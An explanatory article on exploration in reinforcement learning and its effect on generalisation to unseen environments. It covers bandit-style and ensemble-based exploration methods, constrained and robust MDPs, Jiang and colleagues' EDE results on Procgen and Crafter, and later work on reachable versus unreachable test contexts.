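# Exploration in reinforcement learning: robustness, generalisation and the limits set by safety constraints

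## What do exploration, generalisation, robustness and safety constraints mean here?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, observes the result and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward. The agent learns from data produced by its own actions rather than from a fixed set of examples, so if it never opens a certain door, it learns nothing about the room behind it.

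Exploration means taking actions to learn about the environment, rather than because they look best now. Its most obvious use is finding good behaviour in the first place. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) argues that it also affects how well an agent copes with environments it never saw in training. Most earlier work had treated this as a problem of how neural networks represent their inputs. Other researchers want behaviour that holds up when the real world differs from the simulator, or agents that do no damage while they learn. These aims can conflict, because the actions that would teach an agent most about a hazard, such as a cliff edge, can be the ones that cause damage.

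### The vocabulary, on a five-by-five grid

A small grid from the paper by Jiang and colleagues illustrates the basic terms. The state is the square the agent is on, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. The dynamics are the rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action in a state. Here each move has only one possible outcome. The agent goes to the neighbouring square, or stays where it is if the outer wall blocks the move. The agent starts in a corner, and the goal is four squares away along the same edge. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, while every other move gives a reward of −0.04. States, actions, rewards and dynamics together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP.

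A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects. Many problems discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Without discounting, the straight route along the edge takes four moves and has a return of 2 − 3 × 0.04 = 1.88. A detour that steps away from the edge and later back takes six moves and has a return of 1.80.

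The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. If the agent behaves perfectly after its first move, the Q-values at the start are 1.88 for moving towards the goal, 1.84 for bumping into a wall and 1.80 for stepping away from the edge. An agent that had these values for every state could act greedily, which means always taking the action with the highest Q-value.

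But a learner has only estimates. Suppose that these all start at zero and that the agent has so far learned only about the detour. It rates the detour at 1.80 and the untried straight route at zero, so a greedy agent will always take the detour. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the everyday example of a shopper who always walks to the supermarket by the same route. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) notes that the convergence proof for Q-learning, the standard method for estimating Q-values from experience, therefore assumes that the agent visits every pair of state and action often enough. One simple remedy is to start the estimates high instead of at zero, so that the agent rates untried actions highly until experience lowers their estimates.

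### Four ways to explore

The simplest exploration method in wide use is epsilon-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action that looks best, and with probability ε it picks one at random. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a form in which the random pick can also land on the best action, so that action has probability 1 − ε + ε/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, and each of the others has probability ε/|A|. On the grid with ε = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.925 and 0.025. Because the agent usually takes the action that looks best, it rarely explores for several moves in a row. The chance of four particular moves in a row, none of which looks best at the time, is 0.025⁴, or about one in 2.6 million.

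An upper-confidence bonus directs the exploring at what the agent has seldom tried. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Take c = 1 and t = 1,000. An action with an estimate of 1.80 and 500 trials scores about 1.92. One with an estimate of only 0.90 but five trials scores about 2.08, and the agent tries it again. As the count grows the bonus shrinks, and a poor action drops out. The idea comes from bandit problems, which have a single state, and there it has strong guarantees. Jiang and colleagues point out that this simple transfer to many states does not inherit them.

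Intrinsic rewards for novelty add a bonus to the reward itself, such as 1/√N(s) whenever the agent enters a state it has visited N(s) times. Because the bonus is part of the return, it contributes to the Q-values of earlier states and can lead the agent towards a new region many steps away. Counting fails when the states are camera images, since hardly any image occurs twice. Random network distillation, one of the substitutes Murphy describes, trains a neural network to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. The prediction error is low for inputs like those seen before and high for unfamiliar ones, so it can replace the count as a measure of novelty.

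Rewarding prediction error has its own problem when the agent predicts what will happen next. The agent will keep watching a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable. The solution is to separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and can be removed by more experience, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and cannot. For example, a fair die has an average surprise of log 6, about 1.79, even for an agent that knows the probability of every outcome. Subtracting this irreducible part leaves a quantity that falls to zero once the agent's model is right, which is better to reward but much harder to compute.

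An entropy bonus rewards the policy for being random. Entropy is a measure of spread: zero for a policy that always takes the same action, and log 4 ≈ 1.39 for one that picks evenly among four. Maximum-entropy RL maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where r is the reward, H the entropy of the policy in the current state and α the weight of the bonus. The weight needs care. At α = 0.1 an agent wandering the grid at random would gain 0.139 per step in entropy and pay 0.04 in reward, so it would do well to put off reaching the goal.

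For a single decision, the policy that maximises this sum is the Boltzmann policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by α. Murphy compares it with epsilon-greedy on two actions. When the estimated values are 4.9 and 5.1, the Boltzmann policy with α = 1 chooses the better action 55% of the time. When they are 1 and 9, it chooses the better action practically every time. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 chooses the better action 95% of the time in both cases. Neither method keeps track of what the agent already knows. An entropy bonus makes the agent's actions more varied but doesn't direct them towards anything in particular, though a theorem links it to robustness against changed dynamics.

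### Three problems, three objectives

Exploration has to serve objectives that differ in what counts as success. Generalisation is about environments the agent has not met. Its usual formal setting is the contextual MDP, a family of related environments, one of which chance draws at the start of each episode. The context c, which may be a random seed or a list of physical parameters, fixes which one it is and stays the same until the episode ends. The aim is the best average return over the test contexts:

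$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[J(\pi,c)\big]$$

where J(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in environment c. If the agent may not learn any further at test time, the field speaks of zero-shot generalisation. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates it with Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels a program generates. The standard protocol trains an agent for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game and then tests it on the full range of levels. In other work the context changes the dynamics alone: *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) varies quantities such as gravity and friction and leaves the reward as it was. Many papers also report the gap between training and test return, which can mislead, since a policy that acts at random has no gap at all.

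Robustness, in the sense of a robust MDP, replaces the average by the worst case:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\; J(\pi,P)$$

Here P stands for the dynamics, and U, the uncertainty set, contains the dynamics close to those of training under which the policy must still perform well. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, define closeness by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. On the grid, a radius of 0.1 would admit any dynamics in which a move goes as planned nine times in ten and otherwise ends in any other square, including squares the agent never reached in training. Support shift occurs when states that matter under the test dynamics are never, or almost never, reached under the training dynamics. It limits what any amount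 of exploration in training can achieve.

Ranking policies by their average return can give the opposite order to ranking them by their worst-case return. Suppose one policy has a return of 10 in nine environments and −50 in a tenth, while another has a return of 3 in all ten. The first policy has a higher average return (4 versus 3) but a much lower worst-case return (−50 versus 3).

A constrained MDP keeps safety apart from reward. Each step has a reward and also a cost, and the total cost must stay within a budget d:

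$$\max_\pi\; J_{\text{reward}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{cost}}(\pi)\le d$$

Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a Mars rover with a cost constraint that limits how often it enters hazardous terrain. The limit applies to the expected cost, so a permitted policy can still exceed it in a single run. The best permitted policy may also have to randomise. If a risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit is 0.3, then the best policy takes the risky action 30 per cent of the time. This randomness is not exploration, because an agent that knew the environment perfectly would behave the same way.

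As written, the constraint applies only to the final policy. Safe exploration requires the policies used during training to satisfy it too. Zheng and Ratliff require this with high probability at every step. To achieve this, they assume that the agent knows the dynamics in advance and has a safe baseline policy, which is known to satisfy the constraint before learning starts. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, let the agent start without knowing the dynamics, but allow some violations as long as their total grows slowly.

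"CMDP" stands for contextual MDP in the survey of zero-shot generalisation and the paper by Jiang and colleagues, but for constrained MDP in the papers by Efroni and colleagues and by Zheng and Ratliff. A theorem about "exploration in CMDPs" may therefore concern unseen environments or safety budgets, and readers can tell which only from the paper's definitions.

### What exploring costs

Regret measures the return that the agent gives up while it learns. Over K episodes it is

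$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{*}-V^{\pi_k}\big)$$

where V* is the expected return of the best allowed policy and the other term is the expected return of the policy used in episode k. An agent that takes the six-move detour for 100 episodes and the straight route ever after has a regret of 100 × 0.08 = 8. What theorists look for is regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε fails this test, because it goes on making random moves long after it has nothing left to learn. For an ordinary MDP with finitely many states, Murphy gives the best achievable worst-case regret as proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so four times the experience means only twice the loss.

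In a robust MDP, the same sum uses worst-case returns. A constrained MDP has two sums, one for reward and one for cost above the budget. Efroni and colleagues distinguish a cost total that counts only the overruns from a weaker one that lets an episode under budget cancel an episode over it, and so can be zero for an agent that broke the limit in half its episodes. An agent that breaks the constraint can also collect more reward than the best allowed policy, which makes its reward regret negative for those episodes.

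Besides incurring regret, exploration uses up data, meaning interactions with the environment, and can do harm. How much each of these matters depends on where the agent explores. In a simulator, crashes do no damage and low scores affect nobody, so the only concerns are the number of steps and the computing time they take. Theorists sometimes assume a more powerful tool, a "generative model" that returns a sample of the next state for any state and action on request. The agent then does not have to find its way to a state before trying an action there, which removes much of the exploration problem. In real-world training, such as with a laboratory robot, each trial takes time and may break the robot. After deployment, poor trials affect whoever relies on the system. Zero-shot generalisation rules out further learning at that stage, although a policy with a memory can still take actions to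 find out which environment it is in.

Concern about the harm predates most of today's AI-safety research. Constrained MDPs go back at least to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) credits a 2014 paper by Pecka and Svoboda for the question of how an agent can respect safety constraints while it is first learning as well as in normal operation. The problem reached a wider audience through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) presented that paper as an effort to ground a speculative debate in real machine-learning research. The running example in *Concrete Problems* was a cleaning robot. As *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) retells it, the robot might try faster ways of mopping and push the mop into an electrical outlet.

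Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the problems on their list. They observed that epsilon-greedy picks random actions without accounting for danger, and that more sophisticated methods could be worse, since following a bad plan for many steps can do more damage than an isolated random move. They favoured exploring in simulators as much as possible, but expected that some real-world exploration would always be necessary because no simulator captures every complex situation. Engineers often use hard-coded rules, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Such rules work when there are few ways to fail and the designers know them all in advance, but these conditions are hard to meet for an agent that runs a power grid.

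## Does exploring more in training help in unseen environments?

An agent that has found the best route through a single environment gains nothing by learning about the rest of it. In a contextual MDP it may gain a good deal, because a place off the best route in one environment can lie on the best route in another. Jiang and colleagues base their argument on this point and illustrate it with a simplified version of bigfish, a Procgen game in which the player is a fish that eats smaller fish and dies on touching a bigger one. From the training start, swimming up leads quickly to a small fish and a reward of 1, while a longer route, down and then right, leads to another small fish. An agent that explores little settles on swimming up, and its training experience fits the rule "swim up" as well as it fits the rule "avoid the big fish". In the test environment a big fish is waiting above. The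 agent that explored little swims up and dies, whereas one that had also tried the longer route would recognise its position and turn right.

The argument holds only if what the agent learns in one environment stays true in the others. Jiang and colleagues assume that a single policy is optimal in every environment of the family, and they acknowledge that not every family overlaps in this way. If the goal moved at test time, accurate Q-values for the old goal would mislead the agent, however thoroughly it had explored.

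### The grid experiment

The five-by-five grid from the previous section tests the idea without a neural network, using a table with one Q-value for each square and move. In training, the agent starts at (0, 0) and the goal is at (4, 0). The test changes only the starting square, to (0, 4), diagonally opposite the goal. The best route from there takes eight moves and has a return of 2 − 7 × 0.04 = 1.72.

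Jiang and colleagues compared Q-learning using epsilon-greedy exploration with Q-learning using an upper-confidence bonus, in 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each. They tried ten exploration strengths per method and kept the one with the best average test return. They scored the agents with exploration switched off. Both methods soon reached the best possible return from the training corner. From the test corner, the upper-confidence agent reliably found the best route, with almost no variation between runs. The epsilon-greedy agent did much worse, and its returns varied widely between runs.

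This happens because each Q-learning update moves an estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next move, so knowledge of the goal travels back one square at a time. Estimates along the training route become accurate early because every episode begins there. Reaching the goal from the far corner takes a chain of eight good estimates, and an epsilon-greedy agent visits that part of the grid less often. More randomness is not enough to fix this. Even with ε at 0.9, the best and highest value tested, the epsilon-greedy agent fell far short of the upper-confidence agent.

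The upper-confidence bonus worked best at a strength of c = 45. At that strength, after 20,000 steps spread evenly over the 96 pairs of non-goal square and move, each bonus is still about 9.8, almost five times the reward at the goal. The agent therefore evens out its visit counts and largely ignores the reward while it trains. This helps because, according to a known bound on Q-learning, the number of steps needed for accurate Q-values everywhere grows in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is the share of steps that go to the least-visited pair. Even coverage gives μ = 1/96. If some pair gets only one step in 10,000, the bound is about 100 times larger.

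Epsilon-greedy Q-learning failed partly because of how it explores and partly because it updates slowly. Sarsa(λ), which updates the whole path at once instead of one step at a time, did better than Q-learning when both used epsilon-greedy exploration. It still did worse than the upper-confidence agent, and its results varied more.

Results were similar in a seven-by-seven grid where the dynamics changed at test time instead of the starting position. Wind blew agents two squares off course with probability 0.4, and the agent that had explored more evenly in training did better from the squares where it landed. In both grids, every square that mattered at test time was reachable in training.

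### How EDE decides where to explore

Visit counts fail in games with image inputs, so Jiang and colleagues propose Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), which uses disagreement between several value estimates instead. EDE extends QR-DQN, a form of deep Q-learning in which a neural network predicts the distribution of returns for each action, not just the mean. The network outputs quantiles, values that divide the distribution into equally likely slices. EDE gives the network several output heads, each of which makes its own prediction from shared image features. The heads start from different random weights and learn from different batches of past experience, so they should agree where the agent has plenty of data and differ where it has little. The Procgen experiments used five heads and 200 quantiles.

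Write θᵢⱼ for quantile j as head i predicts it, θ̄ⱼ for the average of that quantile over the heads, and Q for the average of everything. Then the two kinds of uncertainty are

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\theta_{ij}-\bar\theta_j)^2,\qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{ale}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\bar\theta_j-Q)^2$$

The epistemic part measures how far the heads disagree about the same quantile. The aleatoric part measures how widely returns spread in the heads' shared opinion. Take two heads, two quantiles and two actions:

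| Action | Head A | Head B | Average quantiles | Q | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 10 | 2, 8 | 1, 9 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Right | 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 4, 6 | 5 | 9 | 1 |

Both actions have the same expected return. For left, the heads roughly agree that the outcome is a gamble. For right, they agree that the outcome is fairly certain but not on whether it is good or bad, and more data would settle that. The two parts add up to the variance of all four numbers, 17 for left and 10 for right. (The paper describes the sum as the variance of the Q-value across the ensemble, which can't be right, because for left both heads have a mean of exactly 5.)

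EDE then takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+\varphi\,\hat\sigma_{\text{epi}}(s,a)$$

where φ sets the strength of exploration. With φ = 1, left scores 6 and right scores 8, so the agent tries right. Had it used the total uncertainty, left would have scored about 9.1 and right about 8.2, and the agent would have gone back to the gamble.

Such gambles are common in a contextual MDP. The same image can appear in two levels, with a reward round the corner in one and an enemy in the other, and the agent doesn't know which level it is in. The resulting spread in value is aleatoric, so a bonus for total uncertainty keeps drawing the agent back to these states, just as a bonus for prediction error draws it to television static.

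Jiang and colleagues' agent scored clearly lower on both training and test levels when it explored using total uncertainty instead of only epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data can reduce. An ensemble of ordinary Q-networks, whose disagreement mixes epistemic uncertainty with randomness in the returns, did worse on Procgen than a single network with epsilon-greedy exploration. The ensemble method is competitive on Atari games, where the agent trains and plays in the same environment.

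EDE's last component deals with forgetting. Once the agent plays the training levels well, it stops seeing the states it used to blunder into, and the network may lose what it knew about them. So the 64 workers that collect experience in parallel use the same network with different exploration strengths. Worker k of K multiplies φ by

$$\lambda^{\,1+\frac{k}{K-1}\alpha}$$

With the published settings (φ = 30, λ = 0.6, α = 7), exploration strength ranges from about 18 to about 0.5 across workers, so some keep exploring heavily until the end of training while others play nearly greedily. The method's update step takes about two and a half times as long as QR-DQN's.

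### Results on Procgen

Jiang and colleagues followed the standard Procgen protocol on easy levels, with five random seeds for each of the 16 games, and tuned EDE's settings on bigfish alone. They rescaled the scores to pool the games. On unseen levels, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, and its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, was more than twice as high. Its plain mean was about level with that of IDAAC, then the strongest method on the benchmark. IDAAC's designers had tuned it separately for each game. It builds on PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. Jiang and colleagues call their result state of the art in the preprint, but use the more modest "strong performance" in the abstract of the published version.

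QR-DQN with the epistemic bonus but without varied workers scored lower than full EDE, and QR-DQN with varied workers but no bonus scored lower still. Repeating the same random action for several steps, which carries an agent further from its usual path but ignores what it already knows, helped only slightly. These ablations don't fully isolate the effect of exploration, because adding the epistemic bonus to QR-DQN also adds an ensemble, which may itself stabilise learning. The comparison of total with epistemic uncertainty is cleaner because both agents have the ensemble.

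Pooling the figures also obscures large differences between games. On the paper's test scores, EDE beats PPO in eight games and loses to it in the other eight. It scores 13.3 to PPO's 1.6 in dodgeball, but 0.7 to PPO's 8.4 in miner.

### How much of the gain is better training?

Exploration could also raise test scores by helping an agent learn the training levels faster, since what it learns there may carry over because neural networks tend to generalise. Jiang and colleagues compared seven earlier algorithms and found that, in many Procgen games, those with better training scores also had better test scores, by nearly the same amount. They add that this explanation and the one based on the grid can both be true.

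Their own scores allow a rough check:

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, test | EDE, training | EDE, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Starpilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

In bigfish, EDE leads PPO by 18.3 points on training levels and 18.4 on unseen ones, so better performance in training could explain the whole lead on unseen levels. Dodgeball is similar. Starpilot gives the best evidence of a further benefit, with a lead of 17.9 on training levels and 24.7 on unseen ones. In climber, by contrast, a clear gain in training almost vanishes on unseen levels. EDE and PPO differ in much more than exploration, so none of these comparisons isolates the cause. Still, most of the Procgen gain seems to come from learning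 the training levels better. The grid is stronger evidence that exploration itself helps, because both agents solved training perfectly there and only one passed the test.

In heist, a good training score can be a very misleading guide to performance on unseen levels. The player must collect keys to open locks, and each level scores either 0 or 10. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) reports that purely random play scored 3.15 on unseen heist levels, about twice EDE's score, though the two evaluations were not identical. After 25 million steps, Keshari's PPO agents scored 6.94 on training levels but 3.00 on unseen ones, no better than random play.

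Keshari also found that scores can depend heavily on how the agent picks actions during the test. In miner, PPO agents scored 5.93 when they sampled from their policy and 0.60 when they always took its most probable action. In the released EDE code, the PPO baseline samples its actions, while EDE acts greedily 95% of the time. Acting greedily is the natural choice for a value-based agent, but it means the two columns of test scores come from different rules for picking actions.

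### Crafter measures breadth, not held-out performance

Crafter, the other benchmark in the paper, is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. It has 22 achievements, such as collecting a resource or making a tool, and the score combines their success rates sᵢ, in per cent:

$$S=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\Big)-1$$

This formula rewards breadth. An agent that always completes eleven achievements and never the other eleven scores about 9. If it also completes each of the others in 1% of episodes, its score rises to about 13.

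After a million steps, EDE scored 11.7, against 4.3 for Rainbow, the value-based agent it builds on. PPO scored 4.6, and DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game and plans with it, scored 10.0. A specialised network with about a hundred times as many parameters scored 12.1. Jiang and colleagues credit the exploration method for the gain over Rainbow, but they also changed how the agent represents return distributions, doubled the batch size and stopped replaying important experiences more often.

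Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so it has no fixed training set and does not test agents in held-out environments. As *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) points out, the official score also pools all training episodes, so it counts successes the agent achieved by chance while exploring, whether or not it could repeat them at the end. The result is good evidence that EDE learns efficiently across many worlds, but little evidence of how well it performs in unseen ones.

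### Where the question stands in 2026

Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) have since surpassed EDE's scores without changing how the agent explores. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, they used ordinary PPO and reached an interquartile mean of 0.674 on unseen Procgen levels, on a scale where 1 is optimal play. Their gains came from widening the network, averaging its image features before the final layers, and showing the agent images of 112 × 112 pixels instead of 64 × 64. Training scores are now around 0.9, so most of the remaining room for improvement in this setting is on unseen levels. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues could still argue that the main difficulty was learning the training levels.

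Exploration-based methods have also remained competitive when given larger networks. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, tested VSOP, an algorithm that explores by acting on random samples from its uncertainty about the best policy. Giving VSOP the last 16 frames and a larger network raised its interquartile mean from 0.43 to 0.70. A smaller version of the same change did not help PPO, and it hurt performance in some games. They suggest that PPO gathers too little new information for a larger network to use, so scale helps only with good exploration. Trumpp and colleagues' results count against a strong form of this idea, because plain PPO did benefit from a larger network once the design was right. A weaker form could still hold, as the two papers used different networks.

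Some of EDE's advantage in its best games may come from steadier value estimates rather than better exploration. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, also use an ensemble of quantile estimates, but to stop value estimates from running out of control rather than to improve exploration. Their mean Procgen score was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the original PPO. They saw large gains in bigfish, dodgeball and starpilot, where EDE also did very well, while chaser, heist and maze stayed hard. A stalled agent also doesn't always need to explore more. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, traced some of PPO's plateaus to noisy estimates of its training objective and removed them by collecting more samples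 between updates.

Simply adding exploration to training has had mixed results on Procgen. *Explore-Go* (2024), which starts training episodes with a period of pure exploration, had uneven results. Keshari notes that Zisselman and colleagues improved scores in 2023 by exploring at test time instead. The most encouraging recent result comes from imitation learning, in which an agent copies recorded behaviour. For *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), human players recorded games of maze and heist with part of their view hidden, so they had to search for the goal instead of planning a direct path. Agents that copied these players kept improving on unseen maze levels as training went on, while agents that copied players with a full view overfitted to the demonstrated levels and their test scores fell.

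## How can exploration help with states that training never reaches?

In the grid experiments, the agent could visit during training every square that mattered at test time. Extra exploration worked because it let the agent practise for the test. That can't be the whole explanation for Procgen, whose levels vary so much that *Explore-Go* treats every test level as unreachable from the training levels. It is not obvious why visiting more training states should help an agent with test states it can never reach in training.

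An early experiment suggested that exploration can help even with states that training cannot reach. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents from 40 starting states in small four-room mazes and varied how long the agents kept taking random actions. Training scores hardly changed. The agents that explored for longer did better from new starting positions in the same mazes, as the argument from the grid predicts. They also did better in mazes with doorways in different places, which they could not have reached in training because no action moves a doorway.

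### Reachable and unreachable contexts

*Training on more Reachable Tasks for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between reachable and unreachable states with a house-cleaning robot. If the owner switches it on in an unusual corner, the robot is in a situation it could have driven into during training. But it could not have encountered a new couch position on any route through the old house, because only the owner can move the couch.

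The group revised this paper for the Reinforcement Learning Conference of August 2026, and most of the evidence below comes from the revision, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026). Its definitions are short. A state is reachable if some policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it in the training contexts. A context is reachable if it starts in a reachable state. Write S_r for the set of reachable states and S₀ᵗᵉˢᵗ for the starting states of the test contexts. Then

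$$\text{reachable generalisation: } S_0^{\text{test}}\subseteq S_r,\qquad \text{unreachable generalisation: } S_0^{\text{test}}\cap S_r=\varnothing$$

Describing a context by its starting state works only if the agent can observe everything that affects the rewards and the dynamics. The agent can do this in the maze because the first image shows the doorways and the goal.

Any state the agent can get to from a reachable state is itself reachable, so a policy that is optimal in every reachable state is optimal throughout every test in a reachable context. Weltevrede and colleagues doubt that "generalisation" is the right word for this, because a lookup table containing the optimal action for every reachable state would also pass. In unreachable contexts, the table would have no entry for any state the agent met, and a neural network that was perfect on every reachable state could still do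 arbitrarily badly.

### A false clue on a cross

Weltevrede and colleagues explain the puzzle with a small example. The agent moves on a cross-shaped grid inside a five-by-five image, and reaching the goal at the centre gives a reward of 1. Shortcuts connect the tips of neighbouring arms, so moving right from the top tip leads to the tip of the right arm. Each of the four training contexts starts at the tip of a different arm and has its own background colour. The test contexts have the same four starting positions but a white background. Since no action changes the background, the test contexts are unreachable during training.

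The context with the blue background starts at the top, where the best action is to move down. An agent that always takes the best route from there sees blue only in the top arm, so "if the background is blue, move down" is always correct. Each of the other colours likewise goes with a single best action. The agent's position predicts the best action equally well, so the data provide no reason to prefer a rule based on position to one based on colour. Colour is also more conspicuous, filling 23 of the 25 squares in the image. However, the colour rule doesn't specify an action for a white background.

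If the arms are two squares long and the agent also wanders into the other arms, it can stand on eight squares besides the goal. Whatever the colour of the context, up, down, left and right are each the best action on two of those squares. Guessing the best action from the colour was right every time along the best routes, but it is right in only a quarter of all the reachable states. The position rule still works everywhere, so a network that fits all these states has to use it.

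The experiment's results matched this prediction. Across 100 runs of 50,000 steps each, ordinary PPO solved the training contexts almost perfectly but did not reliably solve the white ones. A PPO agent that began each training episode with up to eight random moves learned more slowly, but it reached about the same training score and did significantly better on the white contexts.

PPO learns from data produced by its current policy, so the false clue gets stronger as the agent improves. Early in training the agent wanders into all four arms, but once it has mastered the task it sees almost nothing except the best routes. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) called this kind of effect policy confounding, in which a policy influences what the agent observes and so can create correlations that hold only while the agent follows that policy. *Breaking Habits* (2025) points out that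 the resulting shortcuts can fail even in the training environment, as soon as something pushes the agent off its usual path.

### Extra states as data augmentation

Engineers who train image classifiers have long used data augmentation to deal with false clues. They add altered copies of the training images, such as cropped or recoloured ones, and keep the labels unchanged. A classifier that sees the same cat in several tints learns that tint doesn't matter. The extra states on the cross have the same effect. The top arm on a green, red or magenta background is a recoloured copy of the top arm on blue, and the correct label is still "down". Ordinary augmentation requires a designer to know in advance which changes are harmless, whereas an exploring agent finds the altered copies by itself.

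The analogy with augmentation also suggests which extra states are useful for unreachable contexts, namely those that look different but call for the same action. *Explore-Go* argues that seeing many such states teaches the network which differences to ignore. This benefit adds to the one on the five-by-five grid of the previous section, where exploring taught the agent what to do in places it would otherwise not have known. Jiang and colleagues had suggested that a network might represent an unreachable state in the same way as a reachable one, so that knowledge carries over. The analogy gives a reason why exploring would make such shared representations more likely.

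Exploration does not guarantee that an agent will act well in states that training never reaches. A network that has learned to ignore four colours may still respond oddly to a fifth. Weltevrede and colleagues expect the benefit to extend beyond the cross mainly because data augmentation has worked widely elsewhere, even with unrealistic changes such as random image filters.

A related theorem covers a special case. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, study policy distillation, in which a fresh network learns to copy an agent that has finished training. They assume that the test states are transformed versions of the training states, such as rotations, and that the transformation leaves the best action unchanged. Their bound on test performance depends on how well training covers the full set of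 transformations:

$$\kappa=\max_{g\in G}\,\min_{b\in B}\,\lVert\psi(g)-\psi(b)\rVert$$

Here G is the set of all transformations, B is the set that occurs in training, and ψ turns each transformation into a matrix. κ is the largest distance from any test transformation to its nearest neighbour in training. In the paper's example, a robot arm reaches for a target from a shoulder that can sit anywhere on a circle. With four evenly spaced shoulder positions in training, the largest distance from a test position to the nearest training position is 45 degrees, which for plane rotations gives κ ≈ 0.77. With eight positions, κ falls to about 0.39.

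The proof assumes exact symmetry and infinitely wide networks. In experiments without these assumptions, averaging several copies distilled on a diverse set of states still generalised significantly better than the original agent. This supports the idea that diverse training states themselves help generalisation. However, the original agent can be wrong in states it rarely visits, and the copies would reproduce its mistakes.

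### Wrong labels for the extra states

A photograph of a cat keeps its correct label when it is recoloured, but an agent has to work out the labels for its extra states. In deep Q-learning (DQN), the label is the Q-learning target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, as estimated by the network itself. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. It works well along the routes the agent usually takes, because the agent keeps trying the actions it rates highest and finds out what they lead to. An exploring agent often enters a state without taking the action its policy recommends there, so it doesn't find out what that action leads to.

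Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.99. An exploring agent steps into a square three moves from the goal and then wanders off. The true value of that square is 0.99², or 0.98, so the correct target for stepping into it is 0.97. But if the agent has never headed for the goal from there and the network estimates the square's value at 0.3, the target is 0.30. Trying the right move once would not fix this, because that move's target also depends on an estimate of the next square's value.

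Some of the benefit remains even when the targets are wrong. On the cross, even a wrong label for a blue square in the left arm would weaken the link between blue and "down". But to fit that label, the network may have to memorise an odd combination of colour and position, which is a new false clue. Weltevrede and colleagues expect the balance between these two effects to vary between environments.

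They measured both effects in Four Rooms, a larger version of the 2023 maze that is still small enough for them to calculate the true optimal value of every reachable state and compare it with the agent's estimate. They call the average gap the value error. When they added a small share of random moves to the stored experience a DQN agent learns from, its training score stayed the same and its score in unreachable mazes rose slightly, but its value error also rose. The extra states seem to have helped more than their wrong targets hurt, which raises the question of whether an agent could have the states without the errors.

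### How Explore-Go collects its data

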